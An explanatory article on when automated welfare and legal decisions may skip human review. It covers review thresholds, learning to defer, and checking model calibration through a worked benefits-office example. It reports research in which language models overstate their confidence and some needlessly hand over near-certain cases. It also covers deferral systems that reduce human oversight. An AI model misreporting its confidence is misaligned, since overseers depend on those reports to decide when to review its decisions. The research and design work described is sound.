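# When to remove human review from automated decisions, and how humans and machines should share legal decisions

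## What does it mean to remove a human from an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a case that a machine produces, whether or not a human then checks it. The machine may apply a few fixed rules, such as refusing anyone whose income is above the limit, or use a model that has learned from past cases. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, includes both in its definition. Human review means a person examining the machine's output on a case, before or after that output takes effect. Removing the human means ending that examination, so that a decision binds someone without any official having looked at it.

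Removing a human from an automated decision means removing the person who looks at each individual claim. Other people still write the rules or pick the training data, choose which cases the machine handles, and usually hear appeals. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law already governs such arrangements, notes that lawmakers tend to focus on the reviewer because an identifiable individual is an easy target for a rule.

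### The decisions at stake

Benefits and tax offices make most of these decisions. New Zealand's social development ministry alone makes millions a year, many of them straightforward, according to its minister in the National Party's *Improving welfare system efficiency*. Even straightforward decisions can go wrong in large numbers. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff formally had to validate the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) reports that South Africa's High Court held the automated vetting of applicants for a relief grant unconstitutional, and that the government has appealed.

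Criminal justice involves fewer decisions, but with more serious consequences. Bail decisions determine whether an accused person awaits trial at home or in a cell, and sentencing determines the punishment after conviction. Machines mostly provide risk scores for these decisions. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool, HART, to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. A person wrongly held can appeal, but can't recover the time already spent in custody.

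Private companies make such decisions too. An employer can dismiss a worker based on a machine's output, and a platform can suspend the account through which a driver or seller earns a living, which comes close to dismissal. Small claims courts handle disputes over sums too small to justify a lawyer's fees. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Courts enforce the award and seldom reconsider its merits, so an arbitrator's mistake is harder to undo than a benefits officer's.

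In any of these settings, an institution can use a machine to complement a human, who still makes the decision, or to substitute for the human and make the decision instead. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale drew this contrast in a 2019 article, which Crootof and colleagues cite, and suggested that complementing humans may serve the rule of law better.

### One claim, three arrangements

In an invented example, a part-time cook asks a benefits office for help with her rent. The office's machine reads her tenancy agreement, payslips and tax record, concludes that she earns too much, and produces a refusal with a confidence of 0.93. Confidence is the machine's estimate of the probability that its decision is right. If these estimates are accurate, about 93 of every 100 claims decided at 0.93 are decided correctly. The cook's refusal is wrong because one of her payslips included four months of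 back pay, which the machine treated as her ordinary wage.

Suppose first that a caseworker has to approve the refusal. The office then has a human in the loop, meaning that no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. The caseworker might open the file, spot the odd payslip and replace the refusal with an award, which is called an override. Or she might have forty files to clear before lunch, miss the payslip and click "approve", and the cook would get the same refusal with a human name at the bottom. Both are cases of a human in the loop, because the definition used by Crootof and colleagues expressly does not require the human to be effective. They chose it because the law often puts people into these positions without making sure that they can do the job. Other writers, and some of the same authors in earlier work, count only "meaningful" involvement, and several legal tests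 depend on that word.

Suppose instead that the refusal goes straight to the cook while a supervisor watches the stream of claims. She sees the daily refusal rate, the complaints and a sample of finished files, and she can reopen a claim or halt the machine. This arrangement is called a human on the loop, because decisions take effect automatically while a person supervises and can intervene. The supervisor will probably never see the cook's file unless it falls into her sample or the machine misreads back pay so often that refusals visibly rise. The EDPS points out that sampling reviews decisions only after they have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed.

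The last possibility is that nobody reviews the decision unless the cook appeals. Writers on the subject call this "off the loop". The example in Crootof and colleagues is a company whose software scans CVs for certain terms and video interviews for signs of personality, then rejects applicants with no human oversight. An office that hears appeals does a little better, but it relies on the person harmed by an error to find it. She has to suspect that something went wrong, and it helps to know that a machine was involved. Work and Income, New Zealand's benefits service, promises in *Automated decision-making* to tell people when it uses automated decisions. Appeals also bring in only the mistakes that hurt the person affected. If the machine had misread the payslip in the cook's favour, she would have had no reason to complain, and the office would not have heard about it from her.

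A machine can also defer, which means handing a case to a person instead of deciding it. Deferral differs from an override in that the machine starts it, and an office can build it into any of these arrangements. The EDPS gives the example of a welfare system that should alert a human and, when necessary, transfer control if income records conflict with declared income or an applicant has no documents to prove hardship. A machine that compared the cook's unusually high payslip with the rest of her year could have done that. The EDPS warns in the same briefing that a system can register high uncertainty and still go ahead if nobody has built a mechanism for handing over.

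These terms are used less consistently than the definitions suggest. In a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", meaning "monitoring the execution of certain decisions". The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote in 2019 that a human in the loop means "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", as quoted in the law firm Kramer Levin's summary, *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. That wording requires only the ability to intervene, so a caseworker who could step in but never does might qualify. The American Bureau of Shipping goes further and applies the term "human in the loop" to a computer that acts unless somebody vetoes it in time, and even to one that acts and then reports. An organisation that claims to have a human in the loop therefore tells the public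 little unless it also says whether the decision waits for that human.

### Levels of automation

Engineers were grading these arrangements long before benefits offices used them. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and nobody could yet build a robot to do one-off jobs on the seabed alone. The compromise was supervisory control, in which a computer acts by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, and a person monitors it and steps in from time to time.

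Out of that work came a ten-level scale. The American Bureau of Shipping bases its own guidance on it, and the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces the steps, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
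4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

The caseworker who must approve the cook's refusal works at level 5. The supervisor of the stream works at level 6 if she can stop a decision before it goes out, and at level 7 if she can't. An office that opens a file only when someone appeals is at about level 8.

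For legal decisions, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters more than any other on the scale, because it changes what happens when the caseworker doesn't respond. If she is off sick at level 5, a backlog builds up, whereas at level 6 the system sends out the refusals without her review.

A single number is too coarse to describe how automated a whole system is. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four functions, each of which designers can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. In the benefits office, these are fetching the payslips, working out the cook's income, refusing the claim and sending the letter. An office might automate the gathering and analysis completely, keep a caseworker only for the choice, and still say that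 a person approves every decision. If her screen shows an income figure above the limit, she will approve the refusal. She will be correct given what she can see, because the error happened in the analysis, where the office had already removed the human.

The same paper argues that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. It therefore proposes judging any level of automation first by how it affects the remaining workers' workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. An office that considers only accuracy when it redesigns a caseworker's job is putting a secondary criterion first.

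### The office's figures, and two thresholds

The invented office decides 10,000 claims a month. Its machine gets 95% of them right and 500 wrong. A review costs £40, and a wrong decision costs £2,000, including all harms. Without review, the errors cost £1 million a month. Reviewing every claim would cost £400,000, which seems worthwhile if reviewers catch most of the errors, though that is far from certain.

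The office cannot review every claim. Its five reviewers can each check 320 claims a month, so together they can review 1,600 of the 10,000 claims it receives, or 16%. Full review would take 32 reviewers. Until the office hires more, either 8,400 claims a month are decided without human review or the queue grows. The office therefore has to decide which claims the reviewers should see.

An average accuracy of 95% can include very different rates for different kinds of claim. Suppose an office receives 9,000 simple claims a month, on which the machine is right 99% of the time, and 1,000 difficult ones, on which it is right 59% of the time. The machine then makes 90 errors a month on the simple claims and 410 on the difficult ones. If its confidence separates the two groups, the office can send all the difficult claims to its reviewers, who will still have time left over.

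To decide some cases without human review, an automated system needs a case threshold, the confidence level above which a single case skips review. If a cook's claim has a confidence of 0.93, it goes out unchecked when the threshold is 0.90, but a person reviews it when the threshold is 0.95. The choice of threshold depends on how the expense of a review compares with the harm of an error. After someone chooses it, software applies it automatically thousands of times a month.

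A release threshold, by contrast, is the evidence an organisation demands before it ends routine review for a whole class of decisions, such as all rent claims from tenants with jobs. Managers apply it once and, if they are careful, again at intervals. They need records of how often the machine was right on claims in that class and whom its errors affected. The machine's own confidence is not enough, because managers also have to find out whether that confidence is reliable. If the rules on back pay change in April, the machine may still report 0.97 confidence in May on claims the new rules affect, because it learned only from the old ones. Each of those claims would pass the case threshold, but the class should fail the release threshold because nobody has yet seen how the machine performs under the new rules.

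People confuse the two partly because both are often expressed as percentages. If a system is 95% accurate across a class of claims, that doesn't justify skipping review of any particular claim. Nor does the system being 99% sure of one claim justify no longer checking the class. The two also depend on each other. An office that lets every claim scored above 0.95 through without review has released a whole class, and it needs evidence to support that release even if nobody noticed making it.

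New Zealand has something close to a release threshold in force. The Ministry of Social Development's *Automated Decision-Making Legislative Enabling Framework* (2025) reports that the ministry was already using automated decisions in 33 processes. In May 2026, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026), Parliament passed a law under urgency that lets the ministry approve an automated system to make any decision under specified provisions, "with appropriate safeguards". The ministry said the changes would not involve generative AI, 1News reported. The main safeguard is a written standard. The ministry's *About MSD’s Automated Decision-Making Standard* says that the standard applies as soon as somebody proposes to automate a decision that could affect a person's entitlement, obligations or sanctions, and that only the chief executive can approve an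 exception, before the automation starts. Legislation requires the ministry to have an approved standard in force at all times and to follow it, according to the Ministry for Regulation's *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system*.

The standard's test therefore applies to a type of decision, before the machine processes any claimant's file. It is harder to say how demanding the test is. An earlier version of the standard, which the Ministry of Social Development (2022) released on request, required automation to make decision-making more efficient and effective while balancing cost, accuracy, reliability and the wellbeing of the people affected. Officials had to work out for themselves how much accuracy was enough.

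## How high should the machine's confidence be before a case skips review?

A case should skip review once the machine's confidence reaches the level where a review costs as much as the harm it prevents. Below that level, a review prevents more harm than it costs, while above it the caseworker's time would do more good on another case. Simple algebra gives the threshold, and engineers had the basic version more than fifty years ago.

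### Chow's reject rule

The problem arose early with machines that read printed characters. When a letter was smudged, the machine could guess, or it could reject the letter and leave it to a person. Rejecting more letters meant fewer misreadings but more work for people. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes a rule under which the machine rejects a case whenever its most likely answer has a probability below a fixed level. If the probabilities are exact, no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer rejections.

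The right level depends on how bad an error is compared with a review. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and sending a case to review counts as a smaller loss, c. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, summarise the result that the machine should decide only if it is at least 1 − c confident. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of two possible answers. If c is 0.2, the machine decides once one answer's probability passes 0.8, whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. So the machine's confidence only has to be accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold.

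In the benefits office, a review costs £40 and a wrong decision costs £2,000. A review therefore costs 2% as much as an error, so Chow's threshold is 0.98. At that confidence, one decision in fifty is wrong, so the expected harm per decision is £40, the same as the cost of a review. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that only this threshold minimises expected cost, provided the stated confidence is accurate. If the machine overstates its confidence by three percentage points, a threshold of 0.98 works like one of 0.95.

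The same study found that language models apply very different thresholds when nobody sets one for them. The researchers gave eight models decisions to predict, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with a hint about how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Each model could act on its prediction or pass the case to a human. The researchers then calculated the accuracy at which each model would hand half its cases to a human. This threshold ranged from 53% for one model to more than 100% for two others, meaning those two tended to hand over even near-certain cases. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. Newer models have since overtaken all eight, but an office that buys one still can't know its threshold without measuring it.

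When the researchers told one small model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as a handover, the share of correct choices between acting and handing over rose only from 62% to 64%. It reached 79% when the model could also reason at length first. Training the model to write out the calculation weighing errors against handovers raised the share to nearly 100%, but only when someone supplied the accuracy figure. It is simpler for an office to take the confidence from the model and do this calculation in ordinary software.

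### When the reviewer can be wrong too

Chow's rule assigns the same fixed cost to every case the machine declines to decide, but in a benefits office those cases go to a reviewer, whose decision can also be wrong. Let p be the machine's confidence, L the loss from a wrong decision, c the cost of a review, and h the chance that the decision is still wrong after review.

If the claim skips review, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. If it goes to a caseworker, the office spends c for certain and still faces an expected loss of hL. Skipping review is therefore at least as good when

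(1 − p)L ≤ c + hL.

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the case threshold:

p ≥ 1 − h − c/L.

The cook's refusal had a confidence of 0.93. Sending it out unchecked carries an expected loss of 0.07 × £2,000, or £140. If caseworkers leave 4% of decisions wrong, a review costs £40 plus £80 of remaining error, or £120. The claim should go to a caseworker, by a margin of £20. The threshold moves with the inputs like this, with a review at £40 throughout:

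| Loss from a wrong decision | Chance of error after review | Case threshold |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 0 | 0.98 |
| £2,000 | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| £2,000 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| £20,000 | 0.04 | 0.958 |

The threshold is lower when reviewers are less reliable, because there is less reason to send them a claim they are likely to get wrong. If h is 0.10, the cook's refusal goes out without review, because a review would cost £240 in all to avert an expected loss of £140.

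A tenfold increase in the stakes, L, moves the threshold by less than two points, and no increase can push it above 1 − h. When the machine's confidence is above 0.96, a caseworker who is wrong 4% of the time makes more mistakes than the machine does, however serious those mistakes are. In the extreme case, a caseworker approves every machine decision. The error rate after review is then the machine's own, 1 − p, so the review costs £40 and improves nothing at any confidence.

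This makes h the most important number in the formula, and it's easy to measure wrongly. The office needs its caseworkers' error rate on claims near the threshold. Their average over all files will usually be too low, since most files are easy and the ones that are hard for the machine are probably hard for people too. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives indirect evidence of this. It compared language models with human annotators on 100 samples. The models erred on 4% to 10% of the samples where the annotators had been confident, and on 24% to 48% of the samples where the annotators had been unsure, though there were only 21 of these. If the caseworkers err on 4% of claims overall but on 8% of those scored around 0.93, the threshold for those claims is 0.90, and the cook's refusal should skip review.

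The office also has to measure h while reviewers are working with the machine, because a handover can change how people decide. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, first without AI and then with it. For some clinicians, the system hid predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. For those hidden predictions, clinicians who saw the message failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% for clinicians without AI, even though each clinician shown the message had first ticked a box confirming that it expressed no opinion. Perhaps they still read the missing prediction as a negative finding. A benefits office that tested its caseworkers on old files without the machine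 could miss an effect like this.

The mix of cases the machine hands over also affects how accurately people judge them. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people sort photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half the pictures were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies also fell when most of the pictures were non-smooth. The researchers suspect that people expect a mixture and start to doubt a long run of identical answers. The participants were paid volunteers looking at galaxies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to caseworkers. But deferral does produce lopsided mixes. Three standard methods, set to hand over about a tenth of a set of chest X-rays, handed over between 38% and 48% of the images in the rarer class.

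### Two errors, two thresholds

So far we have treated all wrong decisions as equally harmful. But a wrongful refusal could mean the cook loses her flat, while a wrongful award means the office pays out money it may partly recover. A single threshold can't reflect that difference, so it helps to ask whether the claimant is eligible instead of whether the machine is right.

Let q be the probability that an applicant is eligible. Suppose a wrongful denial costs £5,000, a wrongful grant costs £1,000, and a review costs £100, made up of £40 for the work and £60 for the errors that remain afterwards. An automatic grant then has an expected cost of (1 − q) × £1,000, and an automatic denial has an expected cost of q × £5,000. A case should skip review when one of these is no more than £100, so the office should grant automatically when q is 0.90 or higher, deny automatically when q is 0.02 or lower,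 and send all other cases to a caseworker.

The machine now needs to be 90% confident to approve a case without review and 98% confident to refuse one. It refused the cook with a confidence of 0.93, so q is 0.07 and denying her automatically has an expected cost of £350. A review costs £100, so it is the better choice.

Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study this double-threshold design by fixing the number of cases that people can review, rather than assigning penalties to errors. They then look for the pair of thresholds that gives the best results within that limit. They show that if the aim is to make as many correct decisions as possible, reviewing a case gains the smaller of q and 1 − q, so the best cases to review are those with q closest to 0.5.

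Unequal costs, which they leave aside, change the answer considerably. In the benefits office, a review is worth most when q is one in six, because the two automatic decisions are then equally bad, each with an expected cost of about £833. When q is 0.5, the cheaper automatic decision is to grant the claim, at an expected cost of £500. An office that sent its caseworkers the claims with q closest to 0.5 would therefore be using their time on the wrong claims.

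Muric and Minton also simulated 10,000 cases at a time under 900 pairs of thresholds. They scored the results by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only when a system finds most of the true positives and raises few false ones. When people reviewed at most 20% of cases, the best attainable score was about 0.93, and further review added less and less. How soon the gains flatten depends on how the machine's scores are spread. Their company's system matches records that refer to the same person or thing. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, and its estimated F1 was above 0.985 with people reviewing under 3% of pairs. That estimate assumes the machine's probabilities are accurate, because Muric and Minton had no correct answers to check them against.

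They also assume that reviewers make no mistakes, so more review can become poor value but can't make decisions worse. Real reviewers do make mistakes, so once the office has reviewed every claim on which a caseworker is more reliable than the machine, each further review adds cost and, on average, errors. With real reviewers, the flat part of the simulated curve would therefore slope downwards.

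### When there aren't enough reviewers

With a single loss of £2,000 and an h of 0.04, the threshold is 0.94. Suppose 2,400 of the office's 10,000 monthly claims score below it. The five reviewers can check only 1,600. If they take the claims with the lowest confidence, the cut-off might fall at 0.88, and the 800 claims between 0.88 and 0.94 will skip review when they should have been checked.

The office can estimate what the shortage of reviewers costs. Reviewing a claim at 0.88 costs £40 and reduces the risk of error by eight percentage points, which is worth £160, so the net gain is £120. A sixth reviewer could check another 320 claims a month, each with a slightly smaller net gain, for a total of somewhat under £38,400. A manager can put that figure in a budget request. Without it, the office is likely to treat 0.88 as its judgment of how much certainty a refusal needs, when the number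 only reflects how many people it employs.

If losses differ between claims, the office should rank claims by the expected gain from review, which is (1 − p − h)L − c, because confidence alone doesn't account for the size of the loss. Reviewing a claim scored at 0.93 gains £560 if a mistake would lead to an eviction costing £20,000. A claim for a small heating supplement, scored at 0.80 with £200 at stake, isn't worth reviewing, since the £40 of work would prevent only £32 of expected harm.

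Reviews also take time, which keeps other claimants waiting. The model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes a penalty for the delay that deferring a case causes to those behind it, so the threshold depends on the current backlog and on how much of the planning period remains. When the queue is full, the machine has to decide every case. That may suit a customer helpline, but in a benefits office two claimants with identical files could get different treatment because one applied in a busy week. An official would struggle to justify this to the one who was refused without review.

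Saketos and colleagues warn that any office could stop reviewing a type of claim too early, because the system gets evidence of the machine's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If a few early results make a type of claim look safer than it is, the system stops deferring those claims and never collects the evidence that would correct the error. Their algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of the machine's accuracy until enough reviews have come back. It assumes that the experts are always right, so a benefits office would need an independent check on its reviewers' decisions, such as a second caseworker or the outcomes of appeals.

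### Learning where the reviewer is weak

Using a single h for all claims is a simplification, since caseworkers may be excellent at tenancy disputes and poor at the accounts of self-employed people. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer, a method in which the machine takes such differences into account when it decides which cases to hand over. In their bail example, if a risk model has low confidence about some group of defendants but the judge is very inaccurate or biased towards the same group, it may be better for the model to make the prediction anyway. They proved that the older reject option is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

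In the formula, h now depends on the claim. Suppose caseworkers get 25% of self-employed claims wrong. The threshold for those claims is then 1 − 0.25 − 0.02, or 0.73, so a claim that the machine decides with only 80% confidence should skip review. If caseworkers get 1% of tenancy claims wrong, the threshold for those is 0.97.

Mozannar and Sontag turned the idea into a practical training method. The machine learns from past cases that include the facts, the correct answer and the human's answer. It can output "defer" as well as the ordinary answers, and training rewards deferring only on cases the human got right. If review carries no extra penalty, the ideal system defers whenever the human is at least as likely as the machine to be right.

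They also showed why it can be a mistake to build the best possible machine first and add the deferral rule later. A simple model fitted to two very different groups of cases may do badly on both. If the human already handles one group well, the model should be trained to fit the other group instead. It would do worse when tested alone, but the human and machine together would do better.

Later work no longer assumes that a reviewer performs equally well all day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy scans they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. Their system tracks a reviewer's recent record and hands over fewer cases as accuracy drops. On an image-sorting task, with simulated reviewers that followed the accuracy curves of three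 real people, it beat an ordinary deferral system by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed those people's actual answers, although for one of the three there were too few data to confirm any gain. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) ties human accuracy to how much work the person has done so far and sets upper and lower limits on each person's load. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that most such systems learn their rule once, from old data, and proposes learning each decision-maker's abilities on the job while respecting capacity limits.

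These methods do not yet seem practical for a benefits office, because they need many past cases with a known correct answer, and an office often learns the correct answer only when somebody appeals. Mou and colleagues warn that records of a reviewer's accuracy could be used to monitor staff. They also warn that if a machine takes over whenever it classifies people as tired, human oversight is reduced at times when the machine itself may be wrong.

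Learning to defer can also give self-employed people fewer human reviews than anyone else, if caseworkers are bad at judging their claims. Madras and colleagues would answer that this protects self-employed people from bad decisions, and they would be right about the error rates. But the office could also train its caseworkers, and that becomes less likely if the system sends these claims to the machine without flagging the problem.

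### Who prices a wrongful eviction?

The formula takes L as given, but there is no agreed figure for the harm of a wrongful eviction or a week in a cell. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that methods of this kind usually rely on such figures, which nobody knows in practice. Its method limits how often the machine may decline to decide cases of each type, so someone has to choose those limits but doesn't have to put a number on the harm.

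The office is badly placed to choose L. A wrongful grant comes out of its budget, while a wrongful refusal saves it money unless the claimant appeals. If the office counted only its own costs, it would set L close to zero for refusals, and under the formula, every refusal would skip review. L has to include what the claimant loses. It seems wise for a legislature or an outside regulator to set L, or at least to publish it so that claimants can challenge it.

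Courts use the standard of proof to weigh one kind of error against another. If wrongly acting against someone is R times as bad as wrongly failing to act, then acting is justified only when the probability that the case against the person is true reaches R/(R + 1). Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Setting R to 10 gives a threshold of about 0.91. The American standard of "clear and convincing" evidence falls between the two. The US Supreme Court required it in *Addington v. Texas* (1979) before a state could confine someone to a mental hospital indefinitely.

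The benefits office considers a wrongful denial five times as bad as a wrongful grant, so with no reviewers available it should refuse a claim only when it is at least 83% sure that the claimant is ineligible. That threshold is stricter than a civil court's standard and less strict than Blackstone's. An office that found it too harsh on claimants, or too generous, could change the ratio and see how the threshold changes.

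Standards of proof can't fully answer this question because they only compare errors with each other, while the threshold for skipping review must also compare an error with the cost of an hour's work. When a review costs £100, the office needs 98% confidence to refuse a case automatically. This is well above Blackstone's figure because a review costs so little compared with the loss of a home. Courts have also mostly refused to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt". And Blackstone's ten to one could equally describe the ratio between the two kinds of mistake a system makes, which depends on how many of the accused are guilty as well as on the threshold.

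Some people reject this calculation because they believe wrongful detention violates a right and can't be weighed against saved staff time, however much is saved. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe made a related argument in "Trial by Mathematics" (1971). He worried that a legal system that calculates an acceptable risk of convicting the innocent does something worse than one that tries to convict no innocent people but convicts some by mistake.

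The usual reply is that any threshold already implies a price for a wrong decision, even if nobody has worked it out. Solving the formula for L gives c/(1 − h − t), where t is the threshold in use. If reviews cost £40 and h is 0.04, an office that lets claims through at 0.90 is acting as if a wrong decision cost £667. At 0.95, the implied figure is £4,000. An office that refuses to name a price for the cook's flat is still using one, and it is hard for her or her lawyer to challenge a number that nobody has stated.

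This reply works against an office that already uses a threshold, but it doesn't show that every kind of decision should have one. A legislature can require a person to decide every detention case, for example, whatever the machine's confidence. With an h of 0.04, no value of L justifies a threshold above 0.96, so such a rule needs a justification other than the number of errors. One possible justification is the belief that a person facing detention is entitled to be heard by someone who can be persuaded.

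For the most serious decisions, the value of L has little effect on the threshold. With £40 reviews and an h of 0.04, raising L from £20,000 to £2 million moves the threshold from 0.958 to just under 0.96. L matters much more to how carefully the office should review. Suppose a second caseworker on each file costs another £40 and halves the remaining error, from 4% to 2%. If L is £2,000, she prevents £40 of expected harm per file, which just covers her cost. If L is £20,000, she prevents £400 per file, and the threshold rises to 0.976 because reviews are now worth more.

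## How can an organisation show that the machine's confidence is earned?

A case threshold of 0.94 protects claimants only if the claims a machine marks 0.94 prove right about 94 times in 100. Statisticians call this agreement between stated confidence and actual results calibration. To check it, the benefits office can take claims the machine has decided, group them by confidence, have people work out the right answers, and count. Suppose it does this for 1,000 claims at each of four levels:

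| Machine's confidence | Right answers if calibrated | Right answers in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 800 | 810 |
| 0.90 | 900 | 890 |
| 0.95 | 950 | 910 |
| 0.99 | 990 | 965 |

The machine's confidence scores are accurate at 0.80 and 0.90 but too high at 0.95 and 0.99, the levels at which claims skip review. Without review, a claim scored 0.95 has an expected loss of £180 (9% of £2,000), while reviewing it would cost £120, including the expected cost of caseworkers' mistakes. Once the office has the audit, it can treat 0.95 as 0.91 and send those claims to a caseworker. Engineers automate the correction with methods such as isotonic regression, which replaces each raw score with the success rate observed around it and never gives a higher score a lower rate.

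Confidence scores can be well calibrated without being useful. The office's machine is right on 95% of all claims, so if it gave every claim a confidence of 0.95, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the scores wouldn't help the office choose which claims to review.

### How calibration breaks

A calibration table covers only the kinds of claim used to build it. If the machine learned from people with monthly payslips and many delivery riders then apply, the old table is little help in judging how far to trust the machine's confidence on their claims. A rule change, like the one on back pay, makes the old table just as unhelpful for familiar kinds of claim.

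Conditions can also change gradually. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) studied American records of kidneys from deceased donors. The share accepted within the first 100 offers fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. A model calibrated on the earlier years would have overestimated the chance of acceptance in the later ones by about 14 percentage points, unless something in the donors' records explained the fall.

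A good average can also hide poor accuracy for one group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims marked 0.95 come from employees and the machine gets 873 of those right, while the other 100 come from self-employed people and it gets 77 right. The total is 950, which matches the stated confidence. But a self-employed claimant whose decision is marked 0.95 has a 23% chance of a wrong answer, and the decision goes out without review because it meets the case threshold. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that people have a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and a table that is accurate only on average wouldn't give these claimants that.

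The remedy is to test each important group and each serious type of error separately. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes this for machines that read invoices and bank statements. A system must stay within separate limits for errors in amounts, signs, dates and identities, and a high overall score can't make up for exceeding one of them. The paper gives no test data for the proposal, but it suits an office whose machine can read every word of a payslip correctly and still record four months' pay as one month's.

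### Getting a confidence out of a language model

A model trained only to sort claims into eligible and ineligible already outputs a probability. A language model outputs text, so the office has to derive a confidence from it.

One source of a confidence score is the model's token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it has to answer in one word, the probability of "refuse" can serve as its confidence in that answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy on exam-style multiple-choice questions. It was under one percentage point before the training that turned the model into an assistant and about seven points afterwards. Token probabilities are also much less informative when a model reasons at length before answering. By the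 time it writes "refuse", its reasoning has already reached that conclusion, so the word gets a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Some suppliers don't release the probabilities.

The office could ask the model how sure it is. Phan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard academic questions. The leading models of early 2025 answered fewer than 15% correctly, and their stated confidence differed from their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. That overstates the problem for an ordinary workload, because the organisers kept only questions that earlier models had failed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared six models that reason at length with similar models that don't, on six sets of questions. The reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36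 comparisons.

A third option is to measure confidence by asking the machine the same question, say, twenty times and taking the share of runs that give the most common answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) reports a test in which models were asked the same factual questions 100 times each. The more often an answer recurred, the more likely it was to be right, and for the strongest model the frequency roughly matched the accuracy. The models' stated confidence, by contrast, was consistently too high. But repetition reveals only the errors that vary from run to run. If a model treats the cook's back pay as her ordinary wage every time, the office will measure a confidence of 1.00 in a wrong answer.

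Newer models have overtaken all of these, and the next version of a model may not be calibrated like the last. An office should treat any such number as a raw score, correct it against its own audited claims, and do so again whenever the supplier updates the model.

### What counts as an error

All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answers. A payslip has a correct total, but whether two flatmates live together as a couple is a judgment, and competent officials will disagree about it. An office has to choose what to count as the right answer, and that choice affects the error rate it reports.

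Reversal on appeal is the easiest measure to collect, but it can miss most errors. Suppose 300 of the office's 500 monthly errors are wrongful refusals, a fifth of those claimants appeal, and all of them win. The office records 60 errors in 10,000 decisions, or 0.6%, when the true rate is 5%. Reversal rates can also overstate errors. According to the legal publisher Chambers, taxpayers have historically won more than 70% of objections in Germany. That doesn't show that most German tax assessments are wrong, because people object mainly when they have a reason to, and some presumably win by sending in a document the tax office had never seen.

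An office's years of old decisions supply many more answers to test a machine against. But a machine that copied those decisions, mistakes included, would get a perfect score. Pollack and colleagues write that past decisions "record what was done rather than what should have been done."

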